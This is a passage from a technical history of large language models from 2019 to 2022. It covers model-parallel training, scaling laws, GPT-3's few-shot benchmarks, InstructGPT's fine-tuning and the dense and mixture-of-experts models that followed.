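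Nvidia trained its 8.3-billion-parameter model by splitting it over 8 cards and running 64 copies of that arrangement, 512 cards in all. Eight cards ran at 77% of the speed that perfect scaling from one card would give. But the method depends on fast connections, and cards in different servers exchange data much more slowly than cards in the same one. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two 16-card servers, each card ran at under 5% of its peak speed, compared with 30% in Nvidia's single-card test. (Villalobos and colleagues later suggested that this difficulty partly explained why so few models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters.)

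### Pipeline parallelism: giving each card some of the layers

Pipeline parallelism assigns whole layers to cards. With 72 layers and 8 cards, the first card takes layers 1 to 9, the second takes 10 to 18, and so on. Each card passes on only the output vectors of its last layer, so the cards exchange much less data.

Card 2 cannot start until card 1 has finished, so if the cards handled one batch at a time, seven of the eight would always be idle. To reduce this idle time, engineers cut each batch into small pieces and feed them in one after another, so that card 1 works on the second piece while card 2 works on the first. Cards still sit idle at the start and end of every batch. Shortening that time requires more pieces and therefore a larger batch, and very large batches can slow down learning.

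### ZeRO: splitting the optimiser state

Rajbhandari and colleagues developed ZeRO, a form of data parallelism that avoids duplicating the optimiser state on every card. This state consists of the 32-bit copy, momentum and variance that the update algorithm uses, and it takes up 12 of the 16 bytes that each parameter needs in training. Ordinary data parallelism stores all of it on every card, although the cards all compute identical updates. ZeRO has each card update only a share of the parameters. The card keeps the optimiser state for that share, computes the new values and sends them to the other cards.

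ZeRO can split the gradients in the same way, with each card sending each gradient to the card responsible for it and then deleting its own copy. The last stage also splits the parameters. Cards then have to send one another each layer's parameters whenever they need them, which adds 50% to the data they exchange, whereas the first two stages don't add any.

For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 cards, each method needs the following memory, before activations:

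| Method | What each card stores | Memory per card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | Everything | 120 GB |
| Tensor parallelism in groups of 8 | An eighth of every layer | 15 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism in groups of 8 | An eighth of the layers | 15 GB |
| ZeRO, optimiser state split | All parameters and gradients, 1/64 of the optimiser state | 31.4 GB |
| ZeRO, gradients split too | All parameters, 1/64 of the rest | 16.6 GB |
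| ZeRO, parameters split too | 1/64 of everything | 1.9 GB |

In speed tests, the first two stages combined with tensor parallelism ran models of up to 170 billion parameters on 400 cards. The first two stages alone could handle 13 billion, without programmers having to rewrite the model. The main obstacle was now the amount of arithmetic rather than memory. Rajbhandari and colleagues expected a trillion-parameter model to fit on 1,024 cards but to take more than a year to train on them.

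### What the extra size did for Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG

Nvidia trained three models like GPT-2 at different sizes, each on 157 billion tokens. The largest took about nine days to train. Nvidia measured perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely words.

| Parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA accuracy |
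| --- | --- | --- |
| 355 million | 19.3 | 45.2% |
| 2.5 billion | 12.8 | 61.7% |
| 8.3 billion | 10.8 | 66.5% |
| Best earlier result | 15.8 | 63.2% |

Nvidia also trained larger versions of BERT and fine-tuned them. Lan and colleagues had found that a BERT of about 1.3 billion parameters did worse than BERT-large. Shoeybi and colleagues at Nvidia fixed this by moving a step called layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each vector on a steady scale. With that change, accuracy on MNLI rose from 89.7% at 336 million parameters to 91.4% at 3.9 billion. On the RACE exam questions, a harder reading test, it rose much more, from 83.0% to 89.5%.

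*Turing-NLG* (Rosset, 2020) describes a Microsoft model with 78 layers and a width of 4,256, or 17.2 billion parameters by the parameter formula. It was trained on as many tokens as Nvidia's model. With ZeRO, Microsoft could split the model over 4 cards instead of 16 and train it on 256 cards, where Nvidia's software alone would have needed 1,024. The model's perplexity on the same Wikipedia articles was 10.2, a small improvement on the 10.8 of Nvidia's model, which had half as many parameters.

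Microsoft still fine-tuned Turing-NLG for practical tasks. For summarisation, it used about four million examples from nearly all the public datasets. For answering questions in full sentences, it had at most 100,000 examples, but after a few thousand the model already beat an older system that had gone through the whole set several times. Microsoft Research's *Turing-NLG* post used this result to argue for training one large model and sharing it among many tasks, because labelled examples are expensive. Outsiders could not easily test the claim because Microsoft offered only a private demonstration to a small group of academics.

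### T5: fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced Google's T5, which treats every task as turning one text into another. When fine-tuned to translate, T5 receives "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to output "Das ist gut." To judge whether one sentence follows from another, it learns to output a word such as "entailment". BERT needed a new output layer for each task, but T5 could use the same model and training procedure for all of them.

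T5 has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. For pretraining, Google removed 15% of the tokens, in short stretches, and trained the model to fill them in. It pretrained five sizes of the model on about a trillion tokens each and then fine-tuned them.

| Parameters | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (F1) | Summarising news (ROUGE-2) | English to German (BLEU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
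| 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 | 87.2 | 19.6 | 26.7 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 | 92.1 | 20.3 | 30.9 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 | 93.8 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 21.0 | 31.8 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 | 96.2 | 21.6 | 32.1 |
| Best earlier result | 89.4 | 84.6 | 95.5 | 20.3 | 33.8 |

The largest T5 model beat the best earlier results on 18 of 24 tasks. It gained most on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, where it came within a point of the human score of 89.8. Increasing the model's size beyond 770 million parameters barely improved translation, perhaps because Google had pretrained T5 only on English.

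Google and OpenAI both tested summarisation on the same collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles. GPT-2, which was prompted, had a ROUGE-2 score of 8.3, while the smallest T5, which was fine-tuned and had a twenty-fifth as many parameters, scored 19.6. The teams generated their summaries differently, but a gap that large must come mostly from fine-tuning. In 2019, fine-tuning a small model was a much better way to get good summaries than prompting a large one.

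At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for fine-tuning the largest T5 takes 176 GB, which requires six 32 GB cards, not counting activations. (Google used a training algorithm that stores less.) Raffel and colleagues tried methods that save compute by updating only some of the parameters, but updating all of them worked best. The server that scored SQuAD entries was not powerful enough to run the model, so Google had to report results on the development set.

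Pretraining was even less accessible. Each token passes through only about half of T5's parameters, so pretraining took an estimated 3.3×10²² FLOP, about four times the compute Nvidia used for its 8.3-billion-parameter model. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) estimated the cost of training even the much smaller BERT at cloud prices. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) quotes the range as $50,000 to $1.6 million, depending on model size, and calls it unaffordable for most research institutions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) objected that hardware costs were restricting access to the most accurate models "on the basis of finances".

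Google released all the T5 models, so other groups did not have to repeat the pretraining. But Raffel and colleagues noted that people with little labelled data, who benefit most from a pretrained model, often have little computing power too. They called for research into models that need less computing power.

### The scaling laws of January 2020

By the end of 2019, it was clear that larger models did better, but a developer with a fixed budget still had to choose between a larger model and longer training. To guide this choice, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many transformers, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and recorded each model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss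 of 2.3 corresponds to a perplexity of 10.

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, which means that multiplying the quantity by a fixed factor always multiplied the loss by a fixed factor:

- L = (8.8×10¹³ / N)^0.076 for a model of N parameters with plenty of data and training
- L = (5.4×10¹³ / D)^0.095 for a large model with only D tokens of text to learn from
- L = (3.1×10⁸ / C)^0.050 for training compute C, divided in the best way between model size and training, where C is in petaflop-days of 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP

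Ten times the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 16%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. These gains are small and shrink in absolute terms as models grow, but the trend continued throughout the tested range.

To find the best way to spend compute, the team fitted another formula, in which S is the number of times training updates the parameters:

L = (6.5×10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

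The first term is the loss that a model of this size would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the penalty for stopping early. Doubling S cuts the penalty by 41%, whereas doubling N cuts the first term by only 5%. The penalty therefore soon becomes too small to matter, and then only a larger model helps much. The best point to stop is when the penalty is about 10% of the first term. Kaplan and colleagues guessed that researchers usually trained until it was about 2%. Stopping at 10% with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

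It follows that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is about five times larger and trained on about twice as many tokens. Nvidia used around 7.8×10²¹ FLOP to train its 8.3-billion-parameter model on 157 billion tokens. For that much compute, the formula gives roughly 30 billion parameters and about 43 billion tokens. This estimate extrapolates the law to a model twenty times larger than any in the experiments.

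Google's experiments pointed in the same direction. Raffel and colleagues started with a 220-million-parameter model that scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE and tested different ways of using four times the compute. Training for four times as long raised the score to 74.7, doubling both size and training time raised it to 77.2, and quadrupling the size raised it to 78.0. T5 has a different design from the models behind the scaling laws, and its scores were measured after fine-tuning, so these results are useful independent support.

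The results from Nvidia and Microsoft fit less well. Going from 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters lowered the loss on Wikipedia articles by 14%, as the first law predicts. But going from 8.3 to 17 billion lowered it by only 2.4%, when the law predicts about 5%. One likely reason is a shortage of text, since Nvidia's collection held about 36 billion tokens and the model went through it more than four times. A model of 8.3 billion parameters needs about 110 billion different tokens to avoid overfitting, according to another of Kaplan and colleagues' formulas.

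The team also acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws and did not know whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. They noted that the laws contradicted each other when extended far enough, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to support the predicted loss.

Even so, the paper gave developers strong reasons to concentrate on parameter count. They could now estimate how good a model would be before training it. The choice between deep and wide networks hardly mattered, so size was the main decision, and the recommended amount of text grew so slowly with model size that data seemed unlikely to run short. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It also noted that hardware limits had kept models smaller than the ideal size, and new parallel methods were loosening those limits at the same time. From 2022 onwards,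 researchers revised the advice in favour of smaller models and more text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines the disagreement between the two sets of laws.

In early 2020, the scaling laws gave no reason to stop at 17 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues expected them to break down at around a trillion, though they warned that this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

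## 2020: GPT-3 and the turn to prompting

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Turing-NLG. Brown and colleagues tested it on more than two dozen datasets by prompting alone, without fine-tuning, and on a few of them it beat the best fine-tuned systems. A year earlier, GPT-2 had trailed the best systems trained for question answering, summarisation and translation.

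### Eight models of increasing size

To measure the effect of size, Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. All eight have nearly the same design as GPT-2, can process up to 2,048 tokens at once, and were trained on 300 billion tokens. Differences between their scores therefore come from size and the extra compute it requires. The largest took about 1,400 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

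Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The raw collection for 2016 to 2019 was 45 TB compressed, and much of it was low quality. OpenAI trained a simple classifier to recognise pages like those it had collected for GPT-2, mostly kept the pages that scored well, and removed near-duplicates. That left 570 GB, or about 410 billion tokens. OpenAI added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a larger version of GPT-2's web pages, and sampled all of these except the larger book collection more often than their size warranted. Training went through Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

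Brown and colleagues followed the scaling laws and used their compute to train a large model on relatively little text. By the same rough formula, the compute behind GPT-3 would have suited an even larger model, with about 450 billion parameters, trained on only 120 billion tokens. Prediction error across the eight models continued to fall along the expected curve, with at most a slight bend at the largest sizes.

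### Zero-, one- and few-shot tests

For each question in a test set, the few-shot procedure was as follows:

1. Draw a number of solved examples, K, at random from the task's training set. The limit on K is what fits into 2,048 tokens.
2. Write the examples one after another, sometimes with an instruction at the top, and end with the new question and no answer.
3. If the question has fixed options, take the most probable one, after adjusting for length. For yes-or-no tasks the options were words such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. If the answer is free text, let the model write it.

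The one-shot tests put one example in the prompt (K = 1), and the zero-shot tests put none (K = 0). When a dataset had a separate development set, the team tried several values of K on it and kept the best.

The LAMBADA test, in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, illustrates what the examples do. An ordinary language model has no way to know that the passage ends with the next word, so it gives some of its probability to words that would carry the sentence on. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises. Here is a complete prompt in their format, with invented sentences and three examples instead of the 15 they used:

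```
Fill in blank:

Nina had left her umbrella at the office, and now it was starting to ____. -> rain

The baker opened the oven and took out a fresh loaf of ____. -> bread

Tom counted his coins twice. He could not afford the bus, so he would have to ____. -> walk

Ella kept a parrot and a rabbit. The parrot had sat on her shoulder all morning, but she had not yet seen the ____. ->
```

The most probable continuation should now be "rabbit", because the examples show that the answer is a single word that completes the passage. GPT-3 got 76.2% of LAMBADA right with plain passages and 86.4% with this format. A single example was not enough to convey the format and lowered the score to 72.5%.

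### How accuracy changed with size

The table shows few-shot scores, in per cent, for all eight models. The SuperGLUE figures are averages on the development sets.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Two-digit addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 22.0 | 7.0 | 50.2 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 40.4 | 16.3 | 56.2 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 63.2 | 26.5 | 56.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 57.0 | 32.1 | 60.0 | 4.5 |
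| 2.7 billion | 78.1 | 42.3 | 64.3 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 79.1 | 51.6 | 63.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 81.3 | 57.5 | 66.9 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 86.4 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 100.0 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, rises steadily with model size. Accuracy on addition stays very low until 6.7 billion parameters, then jumps. The last step in the table is a factor of 13, while the others are factors of two or three, so some of the jump at the end reflects the missing sizes in between. But accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% with a single doubling of the parameter count.

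Larger models usually gained more from the examples. On SuperGLUE, 32 examples added about 10 points to the smallest model's zero-shot score and 15 to the largest's. On LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised GPT-3's by 10 points. TriviaQA was an exception: the 13-billion-parameter model gained the most, 16 points, while GPT-3 gained only 7, having already answered 64.3% correctly with no examples.

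Larger models also wrote more convincing news articles. Brown and colleagues gave the models the titles of news stories and asked about 80 Americans per model to tell the resulting 200-word articles from real ones. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. The prompt mattered here too, because GPT-3 often treated a title alone as a tweet and wrote replies to it. The team therefore put three real articles before the title.

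### GPT-3 beside fine-tuned systems

For the SuperGLUE test scores, GPT-3's prompt contained 32 examples per task, while BERT-large was fine-tuned on the full training sets, about 125,000 examples.

| Task | What it asks | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a news summary | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
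| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC (F1) | Which answers about a passage are true | 75.4 | 70.0 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB | Whether a text supports a statement | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC | Whether a word means the same in two sentences | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
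| Average | | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 beat BERT-large on average and on four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, without being fine-tuned on them. It was still 17 points behind the best fine-tuned systems, such as T5, which had 11 billion parameters, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. In 2020, someone with plenty of labelled examples and enough hardware for a model of T5's size still did better by fine-tuning.

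GPT-3's best result was on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, where it scored 71.2%. A fine-tuned T5 scored 50.1%, a version of T5 with extra pretraining for questions scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents for the answer scored 68.0%. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9%, up from GPT-2's 4.1% but below the better T5's 36.6% and the search system's 44.5%. A model with 175 billion parameters can store far more facts than one with 11 billion, so the TriviaQA result is stronger evidence for the value of size than of prompting. On LAMBADA, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used the new format to beat the previous record of 68.0%, set by Turing-NLG.

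To test arithmetic, Brown and colleagues wrote their own problems and counted only exact answers as correct. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones. It multiplied two-digit numbers correctly 29% of the time. Memorisation can't explain much of this, because only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training text. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry a 1.

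A more general worry was that the web pages used for training contained test questions. OpenAI tried to remove them, but a bug left some in, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much. The team instead rescored it on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. Its score went from 86.4% to 86.0% on LAMBADA and from 71.2% to 71.3% on TriviaQA. The team marked two other benchmarks as doubtful and dropped several more that were almost entirely in the training text.

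### Where GPT-3 did badly

The WiC result is no better than random guessing. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt, and none helped. GPT-3 had similar trouble whenever it had to compare two pieces of text. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models, it scored between 34% and 40% depending on the round, compared with 33% for guessing.

It also struggled with long passages. On the Chinese high school English exam questions in RACE, it scored 46.8% against 90.0% for the best fine-tuned model. On QuAC, a set of conversations between a student and a teacher about a text, it scored 44.3 against 74.4, and was 13 points below a system built on ELMo. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage, it scored 36.5 against 89.1.

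Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was weak at comparing two texts partly because it reads only from left to right. A model that reads in both directions may compare them better, and Devlin and colleagues had found that this made a difference of nine points on sentence pairs. Brown and colleagues guessed that a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would be better to fine-tune, but they did not train one. Later left-to-right models have scored far higher than GPT-3 did in 2020, so direction was at most part of the explanation.

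### In-context learning

Brown and colleagues use the term "in-context learning" for the way GPT-3 picks up a task from examples in a few-shot prompt. As GPT-3 processes the prompt, its attention layers carry information from the examples into the vectors for the last tokens, which alters the prediction. No parameters change, so the effect does not carry over to a new prompt. Nobody designed GPT-3 to do this. The ability probably comes from training on web text, which is full of lists, tables and exercises in which a pattern repeats.

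It is less clear whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from pretraining. The ability to translate must come mostly from pretraining, since 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. To test the models on tasks that were unlikely to be on the web, the team asked them to restore damaged words.

| Task | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
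| Remove stray symbols from a word ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Put rotated letters back in order ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Reverse a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 can hardly do the first two from an instruction alone, so the examples supply something that the instruction doesn't. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning, though they could not rule out that the training text contained similar puzzles. On other tasks the examples made little difference. GPT-3 resolved the pronouns in a classic set of sentences correctly 88.3% of the time with no examples and 88.6% with many, presumably because it had already learned what to do.

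### Did size force the change?

There is a simple argument that models of this size left researchers with no alternative to prompting. It has four premises:

- Training a separate copy of the model for each task costs too much memory and compute.
- Most people could reach GPT-3 only through OpenAI's own service, so they could not train it.
- Prompting works better the larger the model is.
- Prompting needs few labelled examples.

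Brown and colleagues said they did not fine-tune GPT-3 because they wanted to study what one model could do across tasks, and they called fine-tuning a promising next step. They objected that it needs thousands of labelled examples for every new task, whereas people can usually do a new language task after a sentence of explanation. They also warned that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, so that its score overstates its ability. They listed the expense of running GPT-3 as a limitation and suggested that others could distil it into smaller models for particular jobs.

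Memory was an obstacle to fine-tuning GPT-3, but the amount of computation was not. The training state alone needed at least 88 of the largest graphics cards of 2019, and every task would have added another 350 GB to store. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model with 16 passes over about 13,000 prompts took 4.9 petaflop-days. That is 0.13% of the compute used for pretraining and slightly less than it took to pretrain BERT-large. OpenAI could easily supply that much compute, but a university group with eight graphics cards could not fit the model into memory, at least until researchers developed ways to fine-tune with fewer resources.

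But that group could not have run GPT-3 either, because the model's parameters alone fill the memory of eleven GPUs. Its size was a good reason for an organization with a large cluster to host it and let others use it over the internet. A host can also run training jobs for its customers, so size alone did not limit them to prompting.

In June 2020, OpenAI opened a service through which a program sends in text and receives the model's continuation. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes it as a free private trial lasting two months at first. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the models themselves: it wanted the income, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and it could cut off customers who misused the service but could not take back a downloaded model. Only the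 second reason concerns size, and it doesn't apply to the smaller models. OpenAI did not release even the 125-million-parameter model, which runs on a laptop. Google, by contrast, had published all the sizes of T5, including the 11-billion-parameter one that few people could train.

According to the same announcement, customers could improve results by training on their own examples, so even the interface did not rule out fine-tuning in principle. OpenAI decided who could become a customer and what customers could do, and it reviewed every product they built before it could go live. By September, it had received tens of thousands of requests for access and had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Ouyang and colleagues report that access still ran through a waitlist for most of the following period, and that OpenAI's employees were the first people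 on it.

The experiments with eight models provide good evidence that prompting improves with size. The argument that growth in size led to the move to prompting depends mainly on this improvement. If GPT-3 had scored only as well as GPT-2, few people would have used it without fine-tuning, however hard fine-tuning was. However, fine-tuned models also improved with size and were still ahead on most benchmarks in 2020, so size made prompting good enough for many purposes without making it the better method.

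Prompting greatly reduced the number of labelled examples needed, but the tests overstate the reduction a little. For six of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, the team drew a new set of 32 examples for every question, so the whole test used many more than 32. On the other two, WSC and MultiRC, it used the same examples throughout, as an ordinary user would, and GPT-3 still beat BERT-large on both. On many other datasets, the team used labelled development sets to choose how many examples to put in each prompt. Results also depended on the prompt's wording, which took further trial and error to get right.

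These points explain why prompting became practical and attractive around 2020, and why most people outside the large companies could not train a model like GPT-3 on their own machines. Fine-tuning was still possible, and OpenAI later fine-tuned GPT-3, which made prompting much easier for everyone else.

### Instruction tuning

A model trained only to predict text may continue a request instead of carrying it out. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, someone asks GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3 responds with three more requests for stories. That would be a reasonable continuation of a page of writing exercises. This tendency to continue the text is why GPT-3 so often needed examples in the prompt.

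The remedy was instruction tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction, and then tests it on tasks it has not seen. After this one round of training, users can simply write what they want the model to do. In 2021, two groups assembled large collections of such tasks, Wei and colleagues for FLAN and Sanh and colleagues for T0. Both added written instructions to existing language datasets, such as those for question answering and classification. Ouyang and colleagues say that studies of this kind consistently found improvements on unseen tasks, both with and without examples in the prompt.

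OpenAI's version, InstructGPT, used what its customers typed instead. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of them from customers and some that the contractors made up. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers.
2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. Ranking is efficient, since nine answers in order give 36 comparisons. The team then trained a second model, with 6 billion parameters, to give each answer a score *r*. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer: the probability is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 means even odds and a difference of 2 means about 88%.
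3. InstructGPT answered another 31,000 customer prompts, and the scoring model rated the answers. An algorithm adjusted InstructGPT's parameters to raise the ratings. It also applied a penalty when the answers drifted too far from those of the model from step 1, because otherwise InstructGPT could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

Contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, which had won a small contest in which two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included something invented, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

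Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of the requests asked for writing and ideas, and for these a small model that followed instructions did better than a large one that often strayed from them. The comparison did not measure factual knowledge. Before tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model had answered 32% of the TriviaQA questions in Brown and colleagues' few-shot tests, against 71% for the large one, and tuning on a few tens of thousands of prompts is unlikely to have closed that gap. On a test of whether answers are true, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

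Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt, so one round of training by the developer had replaced the work of finding that prompt. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT, 78% of the time over the FLAN model and 79% over the T0 model. The likely reason is that about 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the tasks that make up most of the public datasets. The comparison used the kind of prompts InstructGPT had trained on, so it gives little evidence of how the three would compare on ordinary benchmarks.

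After the third training step, reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several reading and translation tests. Mixing in ordinary text prediction during this step recovered most of the loss, but InstructGPT still trailed on SQuAD 2.0, DROP and translation. Its training also relied on the judgments of a small group of contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and over 96% of the training data was in English. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

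Fine-tuning the final model took 60 petaflop-days in total, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of fine-tuning was at that time more cost-effective than training a larger model.

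## 2021 to 2022: models of hundreds of billions of parameters

No other developer published a dense model of GPT-3's size until 2021. By mid-2022, nine had trained dense models with 82 to 540 billion parameters. Most stayed close to OpenAI's recipe of a left-to-right transformer, a context window of 2,048 tokens and roughly 300 billion training tokens.

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) |
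| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.1 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 207 | 320 to 410 | 4 to 5 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 | 300 | 3.2 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | September 2021 | 82 | 150, later 300 | 0.7, later 1.5 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 246 | 180 | 2.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 8.6 |
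| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 5.0 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 25 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 | 366 | 3.9 |

The compute column uses the formula 6·N·D for every model so that the rows are comparable. Some developers report higher totals. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives 6.3×10²³ FLOP for Gopher, because the total includes recomputing activations to save memory. *OPT-175B*, a web page of notes on Meta's training run, gives 4.3×10²³, probably for the same reason.

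The token counts are not directly comparable. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir and colleagues, 2021) describes a vocabulary of 256,000 items, five times the size of GPT-3's, which includes whole phrases such as "bank accounts". Jurassic-1 needs 28% fewer tokens than GPT-3 for the same English text, so its 300 billion tokens cover about 39% more text than the same number of GPT-3 tokens. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives no total. Multiplying the training steps by the batch size and text length gives 409 billion tokens, but counting the tokens in the passes listed for each source of text gives only about 320 billion.

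Several developers wanted a model like GPT-3 for another language. Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The internet company Naver therefore gathered 561 billion tokens, most of them Korean, to train HyperCLOVA. Huawei collected 1.1 TB of filtered Chinese text, and the server maker Inspur collected 5 TB.

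In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) compared their model with GPT-3, which had a third as many parameters, and with the best fine-tuned system for each task. The extra parameters improved few-shot scores only modestly.

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Megatron-Turing NLG, few-shot | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE (English exam questions, hard set) | 46.8 | 47.9 | 91.4 |
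| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.5 | 84.8 | 91.4 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 77.7 | 78.9 | 91.3 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 79.3 | 82.4 | 93.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 (adversarial sentence pairs) | 34.0 | 39.6 | 51.4 |

Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size predicts that tripling the parameters lowers the loss by about 8%, so small gains were to be expected. DeepMind's Gopher showed larger gains, beating earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks with comparable results. It improved most in reading comprehension and fact-checking, and least in logic and mathematics. Some developers hardly tested their largest model. Zeng and colleagues ran their few-shot tests on versions of PanGu-α with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters, and described the 207-billion-parameter version as under-trained because its loss was still falling when training stopped.

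### Mixture-of-experts models

The largest parameter counts of the period belonged to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their blocks.

| Model | Developer | Published | Total parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GShard | Google | June 2020 | 600 billion |
| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |

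These totals aren't directly comparable to GPT-3's 175 billion. Extra experts add almost no arithmetic per token, so Wu Dao 2.0, with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, did not necessarily take ten times the compute. Developers also used mixture-of-experts models differently from dense ones. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, knew of no mixture-of-experts model that had been tested with zero-shot or few-shot prompts, and noted that developers were still fine-tuning these models for each task. Smith and colleagues thought it unclear whether such models would be as capable as dense models of the same size.

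PaLM is a dense model with 540 billion parameters, but *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) attributes its size to a sparse design.

### How fast models grew

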